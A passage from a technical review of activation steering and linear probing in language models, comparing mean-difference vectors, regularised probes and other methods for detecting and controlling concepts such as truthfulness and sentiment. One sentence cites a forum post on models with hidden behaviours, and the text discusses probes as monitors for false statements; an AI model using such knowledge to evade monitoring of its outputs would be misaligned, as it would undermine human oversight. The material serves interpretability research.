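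Plain addition often worked well too when the vector was the mean difference between activations. It then tended to keep probability within the relevant word pairs, although the ranking of unrelated words could still change. The mean difference was also an effective probe in these experiments. This supports using the same vector for steering and probing, as long as it comes from differences between activations and not from a classifier's weights.

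### One vector for each of 1,036 concepts

The results above concern the final layer, but researchers usually steer in the middle of the network. The broadest evidence there comes from Scherbakov and colleagues, who built vectors for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite, such as honesty and deception or formality and casualness. Two language models wrote matched stories for each pair in five languages and ten genres. They wrote 1,000 stories per side, or 2,072,000 in all, for about $500. Each vector is the difference between the two sides' mean activations, averaged over all of each story except its first 50 tokens. The researchers computed vectors for six models from three families and used the same kind of vector for detection and steering.

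Given enough data, these vectors are highly reproducible measurements of how a concept shifts the activation. Vectors built from only 8 stories per side were fair detectors, but their directions were unstable. With 128 stories, the median AUROC reached 0.985 to 0.997, and with 500, the cosine between vectors from separate samples was above 0.99.

Vectors agreed less when they were built from two different language models' stories, with a cosine of only about 0.87. A vector built from one model's stories still had a median AUROC of at least 0.993 when tested on the other's, so noticeably different directions can detect a concept almost equally well. Vectors also needed more stories to stabilise when the two sides of the concept used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5 per cent to stabilise in every model. For the faster concepts, part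 of the vector may therefore reflect vocabulary.

To test detection in real text, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text by how strongly some of their tokens aligned with each vector, and kept the top 128 for each side of each concept. Another language model then judged whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. It confirmed at least one highlight in 49 to 54 per cent of these texts. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and about 99 per cent had 16 or more.

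This is good evidence that the vectors respond to their concepts outside the synthetic stories. It doesn't measure how many examples the vectors missed, because the judge saw only the top-ranked texts. Nearly half of those texts had no confirmed highlight for the intended side. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a large projection can come from a related concept with a similar direction.

The steering test used 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 concept pairs and added the vector at every token of the answer, in both directions. The added vector's length was 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 times the typical length of an activation at the steered layer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any rating was 0, so ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.2.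 At the best layer and strength, the average steering score was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B.

These averages don't isolate the effect of steering, because an unsteered answer may already express some of the concept. The researchers also scored unsteered answers to the same prompts, and steering improved on them in all three models. Stronger steering expressed the concept more clearly but made the text less relevant and fluent. At a strength of 0.5, 47 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers steered towards the opposite concept were highly repetitive, compared with 17 per cent of those steered towards the concept. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 1.9 and 0.6 per cent.

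In a smaller experiment, the researchers wrote messages from a user who had taken a painkiller or cough syrup, changed only the dose, and measured the activation just before the model's answer. As the dose rose, projections onto some of the vectors rose too. The projections barely changed when the number was a count of steps walked, so larger numbers alone don't explain the effect. However, the researchers reported only the two most responsive of 1,036 vectors for each model, so the result illustrates what the vectors can detect but doesn't test all of them.

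### Recursive feature machines

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, derive directions for detection and steering from one nonlinear detector, the recursive feature machine. At each layer, it learns to predict from activations whether a text contains the concept. It starts with kernel regression, which bases each prediction mainly on the most similar training examples. Next, it computes the gradient at every example, which is the direction in which the detector's output rises fastest, and combines the gradients into a matrix:

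M = average of (gradient × gradientᵀ)

This matrix, M, changes how the detector measures similarity, giving more weight to differences along influential directions, and the detector is trained again. After several rounds, the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction along which the detector's predictions change most, becomes the concept vector for that layer.

Beaglehole and colleagues steer a model by adding each layer's vector to that layer's activations. With as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, they steered models towards Shakespearean English, poetry and particular programming languages. They also combined two concepts in one answer by adding their vectors. They report that earlier contrastive methods failed to steer some of the concepts.

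For detection, the researchers project the activations onto one or more vectors from the same family at every layer, then train a further predictor on all the projections. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this predictor was 93.8 per cent accurate on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations. The method of Zou and colleagues reached 77.3 per cent, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o, prompted to judge the text, reached 65.2 per cent.

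But ordinary probes were close behind. Logistic regression on the best single layer scored 92.8 per cent, compared with 91.6 per cent for a recursive feature machine on one layer. The new method had a clearer advantage when the researchers transferred directions learned from question answering to general hallucination detection, where the single-layer scores were 82.0 per cent for the recursive feature machine and 71.0 per cent for logistic regression.

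The results support using one training procedure for detection and steering, but not the stronger claim that one direction is enough for both. The accuracy figures are for complete detectors, some of which pool every layer, so they don't show how well a single steering vector would detect the concept by itself. The gradients also come from the detector, not the language model, so training doesn't reward a direction for its effect on the model's output.

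### The missing comparison

Neither Scherbakov and colleagues nor Beaglehole and colleagues tested whether a different vector would have detected or steered better. The story vectors do both, but a trained probe might have found more examples in the web text, and a vector optimised by gradient descent might have steered with less repetition. Beaglehole and colleagues compared their method with others, but they didn't search separately for the best detecting and steering directions at a given layer. A direct test would use one concept, model and layer, and measure every candidate's AUROC on the same held-out texts. It would then add each candidate at the same length and compare the change in output and the side effects. Sadeghi and Becker made a comparison of this kind and found that the best probe was not the best steering direction.

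## The case for a different vector for each job

The opposing view is that detecting a concept, measuring its effect and controlling the output are different problems, so one vector will rarely be the best for all three. The two-number film-review example was designed so that the best detector, the concept's own effect and the best steering vector would differ. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the best vectors for detection and steering also differ in real models.

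### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Earlier comparisons set a trained probe against the mean difference and checked which one steered better. Sadeghi and Becker examine the whole range of regularised directions, from a covariance-corrected probe at small λ to the mean difference at large λ:

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. They then scale the result to length 1.

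The same λ can be large for one model and tiny for another, so λ is expressed as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. This variance is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B but between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The family covers 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference.

The third model is Qwen3.5-9B. In each model, the main analysis uses one layer slightly before the middle. The truthfulness data are the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, with 5,882 answers labelled true or false, and the sentiment data are 2,000 Yelp reviews. Half of the questions and reviews are used to compute the directions and the other half to test them. AUROC measures detection. For sentiment, the steering effect is the change in the odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones. For truthfulness, it is the change in the gap between the log probability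 of the true answer and that of the most probable false one.

Because some directions disturb the whole model more than others, Sadeghi and Becker compare them at the same side effect, not at the same length of push. They take 200 sentences from Wikipedia and compare the model's next-token probabilities without steering (p) and with steering (q):

K = average over sentences of Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

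K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering. It is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged and grows as they move apart. For each model and concept, the target K is the value produced by adding the mean difference at one tenth of the activation's length, or one hundredth for Gemma, whose activations are far longer. The comparison then uses each direction at the strength that produces this K.

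To find that strength, they try six strengths and interpolate along √K, because K grows with the square of the strength for small pushes. Suppose a direction has an effect of 0.1 at K = 0.0004 and 0.2 at K = 0.0016, and the budget is K = 0.0009. The square roots are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, so the budget lies halfway between the two measurements on the √K scale, and the estimated effect is 0.15.

This method is fairer to probes than equal lengths would be. Directions near the probe end disturb neutral text less, so within the same budget they could be applied at 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength of the mean difference. But K measures only the effect on the next token after neutral sentences, so two directions with the same K could still do different amounts of damage to a long text or to the answers a researcher cares about.

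The pushes are also gentle. Scherbakov and colleagues, for example, used one tenth of the activation's length as their weakest setting. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison with budgets from a quarter to four times the original, and the best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond every time. Four times the budget is only about twice the strength, because K grows with the square of the strength.

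### The best probe was not the best steering direction

Detection worked best near λ = τ for both concepts in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC dropped to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

The table shows steering effects as percentages of the mean difference's effect at the same level of side effects. The "best direction" is the one that steered best on one held-out set, and its effect is measured on another.

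| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

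In the main experiment, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent better than the mean difference. However, the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. In all six cases, the best directions for detection and steering were still in different parts of the family.

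The probe's strong matched result for truthfulness in Gemma mainly reflects a weaker mean difference. For this control, the researchers removed an instruction that asked the model to take questions literally and decline to comment unless certain. Without that instruction, the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19, which raised all the percentages calculated from it.

They also repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they found every direction within one standard error of the best for detection, and did the same for steering. The steering set was closer than the detection set to the mean difference in every combination except truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer the model towards true answers. In 55 of the other 59, the two sets did not overlap. The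 60 results are far from independent, because they share three models and two data sets, but they make it unlikely that the main finding depends on a lucky choice of layer.

A simple rule explains much of the pattern. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the output, a direction's relative effect should be

(its strength ÷ the strength of the mean difference) × its cosine with the mean difference

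At λ = τ, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the extra strength the budget allows does not make up for it. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the rule predicts 38 per cent of the mean difference's effect, but the measured value is 21 per cent. Across the whole family, predicted and measured effects have a correlation of at least 0.91 in every case. However, the rule underestimates the effects of some directions, especially in Gemma, so components outside the mean difference can also contribute to steering.

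Gemma's mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it changes the output. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that much of it neither detects the concept nor steers, which is a reason not to attribute the effect of every mean difference to the concept itself. Their positive and negative Yelp reviews are not matched pairs, so the mean difference may include other ways in which the two groups differ. The truthfulness data are better controlled, because the true and false answers share the same questions.

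Detection and steering also varied differently with depth. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the best AUROC barely changed between layer 10 and layer 28, from 0.946 to 0.937, while the effect of steering with the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011. Each layer had its own budget, but layer 28 had the largest, so a smaller budget cannot explain the drop. A high AUROC at a layer is therefore not a good reason to steer there, although the mean difference still steered sentiment strongly in LLaMA's late layers.

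### What the experiment leaves open

Sadeghi and Becker calculate their directions with a formula instead of training probes. With unlimited data from normal distributions of equal covariance, logistic regression would give the Fisher discriminant. But they have fewer examples than dimensions, so a weakly regularised logistic probe may give a different direction. Σ also has no inverse in this case, so the extreme probe end of the family is the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the variation seen within the classes, rather than the Fisher discriminant.

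Sadeghi and Becker cite earlier comparisons, including one by Marks and Tegmark, in which steering with the mean difference worked better than steering with a trained probe. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 forum post on models with hidden behaviours, Harabor, Ye and colleagues report that steering along a probe direction worked no better than steering along random directions.

The three models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The truthfulness directions come from the same benchmark used to test them, so they may not work on other kinds of true and false statements. A change in the odds may not change the model's answer. The study covers single directions, which the researchers mostly added to the activation. They also tried rotating the activation towards each direction while keeping its length. The best direction for detection again differed from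 the best one for steering in the four cases where rotation could reach the budget.

### Carrying a vector to another model

Probes and steering vectors transfer differently between models. A researcher can't copy either one's numbers directly into another model, because the two models have different coordinates. A map fitted on texts that both models have processed can translate between those coordinates, but a probe needs a different map from a steering vector.

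Suppose model B represents everything as model A does, except that its first number is twice as large. An activation (x, y) in A then becomes (2x, y) in B. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it transforms the same way, and (1, 0) becomes (2, 0). A probe is a set of weights for calculating a score. The probe (1, −1) calculates x − y in A, and getting the same score in B requires halving the first weight, which gives (0.5, −1). Doubling that weight instead, as for the steering vector, would give (2, −1) and a score of 4x − y. This score weights x four times as heavily, so subtracting y no longer cancels the noise that x and y share.

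In general, if M(A→B) is the matrix that maps activations from A to B and M(B→A) is the matrix for the way back, then

- steering vector in B = M(A→B) × steering vector in A
- probe in B = M(B→A)ᵀ × probe in A

The ᵀ stands for the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The second rule follows from writing A's activation in terms of B's: w·h_A ≈ w·(M(B→A) h_B) = (M(B→A)ᵀ w)·h_B. The maps also include a constant, but it affects neither rule because it cancels out of a steering vector and shifts all probe scores equally.

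Sadeghi and Becker fitted these maps on 12,800 neutral texts without any concept labels. Three models and two concepts gave 12 transfers. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the AUROC above 0.5 that the target model's own probe achieved. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect that the target's own mean difference had. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 transfers.

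These percentages are not fully comparable, because AUROC has a ceiling. A probe near the ceiling can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85 per cent of its AUROC above chance. Measured by separation, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, and they kept a larger share than the steering vectors in only 9 of the 12 transfers. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. Nine of the transfers were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The advantage of probes is best treated as a tendency in these three models.

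The need for different maps is much better established. Probes sent into Gemma through the steering map lost nearly all their ability to detect the concept. Gemma's own mean difference, when carried to LLaMA and Qwen through the steering map, had 62 to 81 per cent of the effect of those models' own mean differences, but it had almost no effect when carried through the probe map. Someone who uses one vector for both jobs in Gemma would therefore need two different vectors in LLaMA.

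### AxBench and the competition from prompting

Someone who only wants to change the output can also ask for the change in the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training its weights further. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these two options with vector methods and also tested sparse autoencoders. These networks learn, without concept labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Automatic methods then describe in words what each direction seems to represent.

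AxBench covers two layers each of the small models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it takes 500 concepts from such descriptions, for example the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half are ordinary responses from the Gemma model being steered.

The detection test also contains harder negative examples, which use an ambiguous word in the wrong sense. For a concept about river banks, one might mention a bank that lends money. Each method scores every token, and a text's score is its highest token score. In the steering test, the model answers ten general instructions per concept. Another language model scores the answers for concept, relevance and fluency, as in the steering test by Scherbakov and colleagues. The researchers choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report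 the score on the other half.

Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. The mean difference was among the best detectors, but it was not competitive with prompting at steering. Single directions from sparse autoencoders did worse than the mean difference on both tests. Sadeghi and Becker cite AxBench for the finding that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well and still steer differently.

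The mean difference detects concepts well in AxBench, but its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.89 in the experiments on truthfulness and sentiment. The difference in concepts probably explains part of this gap. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge is likely to contain words that identify its topic, but a false answer can use almost the same words as a true one. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini wrote AxBench's positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the mean difference may partly represent the writer's style. The harder negatives provide some protection against this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

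Detection scores also depend on how a researcher combines the scores of a text's tokens. When Sadeghi and Becker took the highest token score, as AxBench does, their AUROC was 0.04 to 0.10 lower than when they used only the last token. But they had calculated their directions from last tokens, while Wu and colleagues trained theirs on all tokens, so the drop does not imply that the AxBench scores are too low.

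ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was the only vector method in AxBench that was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning on steering, and it also detected concepts well. It trains a single vector for both detection and steering. Each token's detection score is the dot product of the vector with the token's activation, with negative values set to zero. The average of the highest few scores determines how much of the vector to add to the activations. Training adjusts the vector so that the model is more likely to produce responses that contain the concept, and penalises detection scores outside the highest few.

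ReFT-r1 is evidence against the claim that a single vector must do badly at one of the jobs. It is also evidence against relying on the mean difference, because its vector, trained partly for its effect on the output, steered better than the mean difference. Like other vectors trained by gradient descent, this vector may not match the concept's own effect on the activation.

The AxBench ranking dates from early 2025. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists many newer methods, including some that rotate activations and others that adjust the steering strength to suit each input. AxBench alone does not establish that prompting also beats these methods, or that the ranking is the same in larger models.

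### Neurons that detect one thing and write another

The model's own MLP neurons also separate detection from output. Each neuron uses one set of weights to calculate a single number, its activation, from the state at one token position. It then multiplies a separate, fixed output vector by this number and adds the result to the residual stream.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the computer program John the Ripper. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. To learn what the neuron contributes, one has to look at its output vector.

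Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as ready-made detectors and steering vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions and the words that their output vectors promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

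We would expect this if detection and steering require different properties of a vector. A trained classifier can combine evidence from the whole activation and subtract noise, which a single neuron can't do nearly as well. Steering requires only a vector that the later layers respond to, and the model itself adds a neuron's output vector to the residual stream. The result also depends on how the neurons were selected. It shows that some neurons have output vectors that steer well, and that these can be found without labels, but an arbitrary neuron's output vector may not steer well.

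### Using two vectors together

If the best probe and the best steering vector differ, a researcher can use the probe to decide when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with 4,000 short factual questions, which the models could answer or decline with "I don't know". They calculated the difference in mean activations between questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. Adding this vector to the activations made the models decline more often.

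Steering every question in this way helped most with uncertain errors, wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again. The share of these that turned into "I don't know" rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. For wrong answers that the model kept repeating, the increase was at most 5 points. Steering also eliminated some correct answers, about 7 per cent of them in LLaMA.

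A probe can serve as a gate, so that the model is steered only on questions the probe flags. For the same loss of correct answers, this converted more uncertain errors than steering every question did: 29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma. But the probe gate met the preset target only in Qwen. The target was to keep at least 80 per cent of the benefit while losing no more than half as many correct answers. In LLaMA, a gate based on the model's uncertainty about its first word met the target.

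*Say What You Know* (2026) similarly uses separate directions for probing and steering in a vision-language model. When a probe and the model's answer disagree, the method steers the answer towards the probe's prediction. It treats the probe direction and the direction that controls the answer as nearly perpendicular, and trains the steering with separate objectives for each, so that changing the answer does not damage the information the probe uses.

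### When the mean difference is good enough

One argument for using a single vector is that the best vector for each job is often only slightly better than the mean difference, which takes little compute and needs no tuning. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of steering in a network that generates particle-physics data, describes the mean difference as the most common steering vector in language models and a strong baseline. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that a mean difference calculated from a model's fine-tuning data is an optimal steering vector, under assumptions that include modelling the activations as an elliptical cloud whose density depends only on the distance from its centre, measured relative to the covariance. How far the result applies to a real model depends on how well such a cloud describes its activations.

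For gentle steering, the experiments largely support the reply. In the main experiment, no direction in Sadeghi and Becker's family steered truthfulness as much as 10 per cent better than the mean difference at the main layers. For sentiment, with matched texts, the best direction was within 3 per cent of the mean difference in LLaMA and Gemma. Qwen is an exception, and so is truthfulness in Gemma without the instruction. At some other layers, intermediate directions steered truthfulness clearly better than the mean difference. A researcher who needs a reasonable steering vector can start with the mean difference, but should test alternatives if the size of the effect matters.

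How well the mean difference detects a concept depends on the concept. It did well on the many concepts in AxBench, and the story vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues had median AUROCs above 0.98. For truthfulness and sentiment in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, however, its AUROC never exceeded 0.89. Even at 0.89, a random negative example outscores a random positive one 11 times in 100, compared with 2 to 4 times for the best probes. The mean difference may therefore be acceptable for finding some positive reviews in a large collection, but it is a poor choice for a monitor that should miss as few false statements as possible.

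Reusing a probe for steering is harder to defend, although it can work. For sentiment, in the main experiment, the best probe in the family steered about as well as the mean difference in all three models. The probe for unanswerable questions did so in Qwen and Gemma, but not in LLaMA. In Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures, *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found that trained probes detected structural features better and steered more reliably than the best single directions from a sparse autoencoder. It didn't compare the probes with the mean difference. But with matched texts, the sentiment direction at λ = τ had only 22 to 54 per cent of the mean difference's effect. Sadeghi and Becker therefore advise against reusing a probe for steering without testing how well it steers.

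## The case against treating a working direction as a concept

Sceptics think a vector can change a model's behaviour without corresponding to anything the model represents as a concept. They doubt that a vector which makes the output more positive is even related to how the model represents positive sentiment, though advocates of one vector and advocates of several mostly agree that it is.

### One vector for four tasks

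The linear representation hypothesis often comes with two further assumptions, which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah spelled out at Anthropic in July 2024.

- **Composition as addition.** The model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. An informal film review would have the vector for informality plus the vector for film reviews.
- **Intensity as scaling.** The more intense a feature is, or the more confident the model is that it is present, the longer its vector. A text that is only probably about Monday would have a shorter Monday vector than one that names the day.

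If the linear representation hypothesis holds, adding the vectors for informality and positive sentiment should produce informal, positive text, and doubling the strength of either vector should make the text more informal or more positive. In November 2026, Hewitt built a counterexample to each prediction in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using common language models and ordinary steering goals.

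In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and applied it at four strengths, each of which steered the model towards only one of four different tasks. One task was to write with negative sentiment. For example, when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, the steered model should produce a reply that another language model judges to be negative. The length of v determined which task the model performed, rather than how intensely it expressed a single concept.

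In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steered towards a different task. Their sum steered towards an unrelated third task, although it should have steered towards the first two.

Hewitt found all these vectors by gradient descent. The training objective favors vectors that make the desired replies more probable. To limit how far the model's predictions move, it also includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity Sadeghi and Becker used for their side-effect budget.

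A few artificial neurons are enough to show how such effects can arise. Suppose a later layer contains neurons that output max(0, input), and z is the strength of the push along v. Three of them could together compute

max(0, z − 1) − 2 × max(0, z − 2) + max(0, z − 3)

This is 0 at z = 1, rises to 1 at z = 2, and is 0 again from z = 3. If the result makes the output more negative, steering along v works only at strengths near 2. Three more neurons with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 would together respond only near z = 4, and could control a different task.

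Addition can fail just as easily. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and suppose that three neurons control three tasks:

| Push | max(0, x − y) | max(0, y − x) | max(0, x + y − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The sum switches off both original tasks and switches on the third. Hewitt's vectors may work by some other mechanism, but it must be nonlinear. If everything after the steered layer were linear, doubling a vector would double its effect, and adding two vectors would add their effects.

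Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, at least in some contexts, but objects to relying on linearity without testing it. Earlier counterexamples came from settings less like everyday steering. For example, Csordás and colleagues found nonlinear, onion-like representations of position in recurrent networks they had trained on a repetition task.

### Steering with a random direction

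If a steering vector works because its direction represents the concept, a random direction should not work. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found that it sometimes does, provided that the strength of the push depends on the context:

h′ = h + (c·h + b)·d

Here d is the steering direction, c is a "sensing vector" and b is a constant. For example, let d = (0, 1), c = (1, 0) and b = −2. For the activation (5, 0), the strength is 5 − 2 = 3, so the result is (5, 3). For (1, 0), the strength is 1 − 2 = −1, so the result is (1, −1). The same direction therefore pushes the two activations in opposite ways.

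Hsu and colleagues computed d at every layer from at most 200 labelled prompts. They kept d fixed while training c and b on ten prompts with desired completions. They tested the method on 11 tasks, including positive sentiment, overly complex vocabulary, translation and step-by-step arithmetic. Letting the strength vary with context made little difference to sentiment, where average accuracy was 87.5 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for a fixed strength. On arithmetic, it raised accuracy from 42 to 76 per cent.

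Next, they replaced d with either a random direction or a direction that changes only one number in the residual stream. They call the second kind a single neuron, although it is not one of the MLP neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied. The table shows average percentage accuracy over the 11 tasks. The "trained" direction comes from a recursive feature machine.

| Direction and strength | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
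|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Random, fixed | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Single number, fixed | 21.3 | 29.0 | 19.3 | 30.5 |
| Trained, context-dependent | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Random, context-dependent | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Single number, context-dependent | 47.8 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.6 |

On six tasks, including arithmetic, translation and avoiding repetition, random directions and single numbers were competitive with the trained directions. The choice of direction still mattered for sentiment and complex vocabulary, the kinds of concept that researchers most often describe as directions.

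The sensing vectors explain much of the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, c and b together contain 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 trained numbers, and their output depends on the activation at each layer and token. d only has to carry that output to the later layers, which a random direction can do. Random directions rarely worked when the strength was fixed. So the experiment is strong evidence against inferring a direction's meaning from the success of a whole steering method, but much weaker evidence against inferring it from the success of ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

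Hsu and colleagues also used each direction as a detector. Averaged over layers and tasks, the trained directions were 93 to 97 per cent accurate and random ones 66 to 68 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Directions learned by two fine-tuning methods purely to change the output reached only 68 to 74 per cent. ReFT-r1, the method that did well at both detection and steering in AxBench, had been trained to do both. Detection accuracy can also mislead, because at the best layer for each task even random directions were 85 to 96 per cent accurate on average.

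### What predicts an unreliable vector

Fixed vectors fail often enough that *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concluded they needed more work to be useful in practice. A vector with a positive effect on average may do nothing for some prompts and have the opposite effect on others.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why some behaviours are harder to steer. Braun computed mean activation differences in Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions.

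The film reviews show why this might matter. Their displacements were (2, 0), (3, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosines with the mean difference, (2, 0), are 1, 0.95 and 0.71. Displacements of (6, 0), (−1, 5) and (1, −5) also average (2, 0), but their cosines with it are 1, −0.20 and 0.20. Both sets give the same steering vector, but in the second set it is close to the direction of only one of the three pairs.

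Steering was also more reliable when the vector separated positive and negative examples well. Good separation isn't required, however, since Sadeghi and Becker's mean difference for truthfulness steered Gemma despite separating the examples poorly. Braun suggests that vectors are unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit that explanation but don't prove it, since poorly chosen examples could also lower both agreement and separation.

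Braun also found that seven styles of prompt gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, and that these worked about equally well overall. The researcher jacob g w likewise reported on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that several steering vectors in one model could produce very similar behaviour. If many vectors have the same effect, a researcher can't tell from that effect which of them, if any, the model uses when it processes ordinary text.

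Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* broke steering vectors for 950 concepts down into sparse autoencoder directions and checked whether the direction labelled with each concept was among them. Across four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching direction was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, which was not significantly better than chance. But the autoencoder is also an uncertain description of the model. In AxBench, single autoencoder directions were worse than the mean difference at both detection and steering, so the mismatch may partly reflect errors in the autoencoder or its labels.

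### Is the effect specific to the intended meaning?

A vector for positive sentiment should not make the model less fluent or worse at arithmetic. Goyal and Daumé call this general specificity in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* and distinguish it from control specificity, which concerns properties closely related to the target. Control specificity is harder to check with neutral text. For example, a supposed truthfulness vector that only makes the model answer "false" more often might have no effect on a Wikipedia article, but it would make the model call more true statements false.

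*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. Yuan and Vlachos gave models a premise and a hypothesis and asked whether the premise entailed or contradicted the hypothesis. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", whereas "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" every time, so it got nearly all the entailment questions right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

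The researchers subtracted the mean activation for failures from the mean for successes and added the result at layer 13 of 16. When they steered only on the contradiction questions, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. But when they applied the same vector to entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the model answered "contradiction" to many of them too. The vector had pushed the model towards the word "contradiction" rather than repairing its reasoning. On three other reasoning benchmarks, it had the same effect as raising the score of that word.

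The cause was a confound. Success on contradictions coincided almost perfectly with the answer "contradiction", so the mean difference captured the label. Using the first principal component instead did not help, and accuracy on entailment questions still fell to 44.2 per cent. Yuan and Vlachos suggest that better data might help, with successes and failures balanced across the two labels so that the label cancels out. Their main result comes from a single small model, but the test is easy to apply elsewhere by steering a model on related cases it already handles correctly and checking whether it still does.

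A vector can also change how a model describes its behaviour more than the behaviour itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of constructing vectors in four models. It applied the same vectors at the same strength while the models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled what the models reported and what they did. A "risk-taking vector" tested only on questionnaires might therefore have little effect on the model's decisions.

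### Changing a state or only an answer

Even a vector with a specific effect might just push the model towards a particular output, rather than change a value that the model goes on to compute with. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task that separates these two possibilities.

In one experiment, a model read a series of moves and wrote down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. At one written state, the researchers edited the activation to represent the opposite bit, without changing the text. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value, so changing the next move should change the result. A vector that only favours one answer would favour it whatever the next move was.

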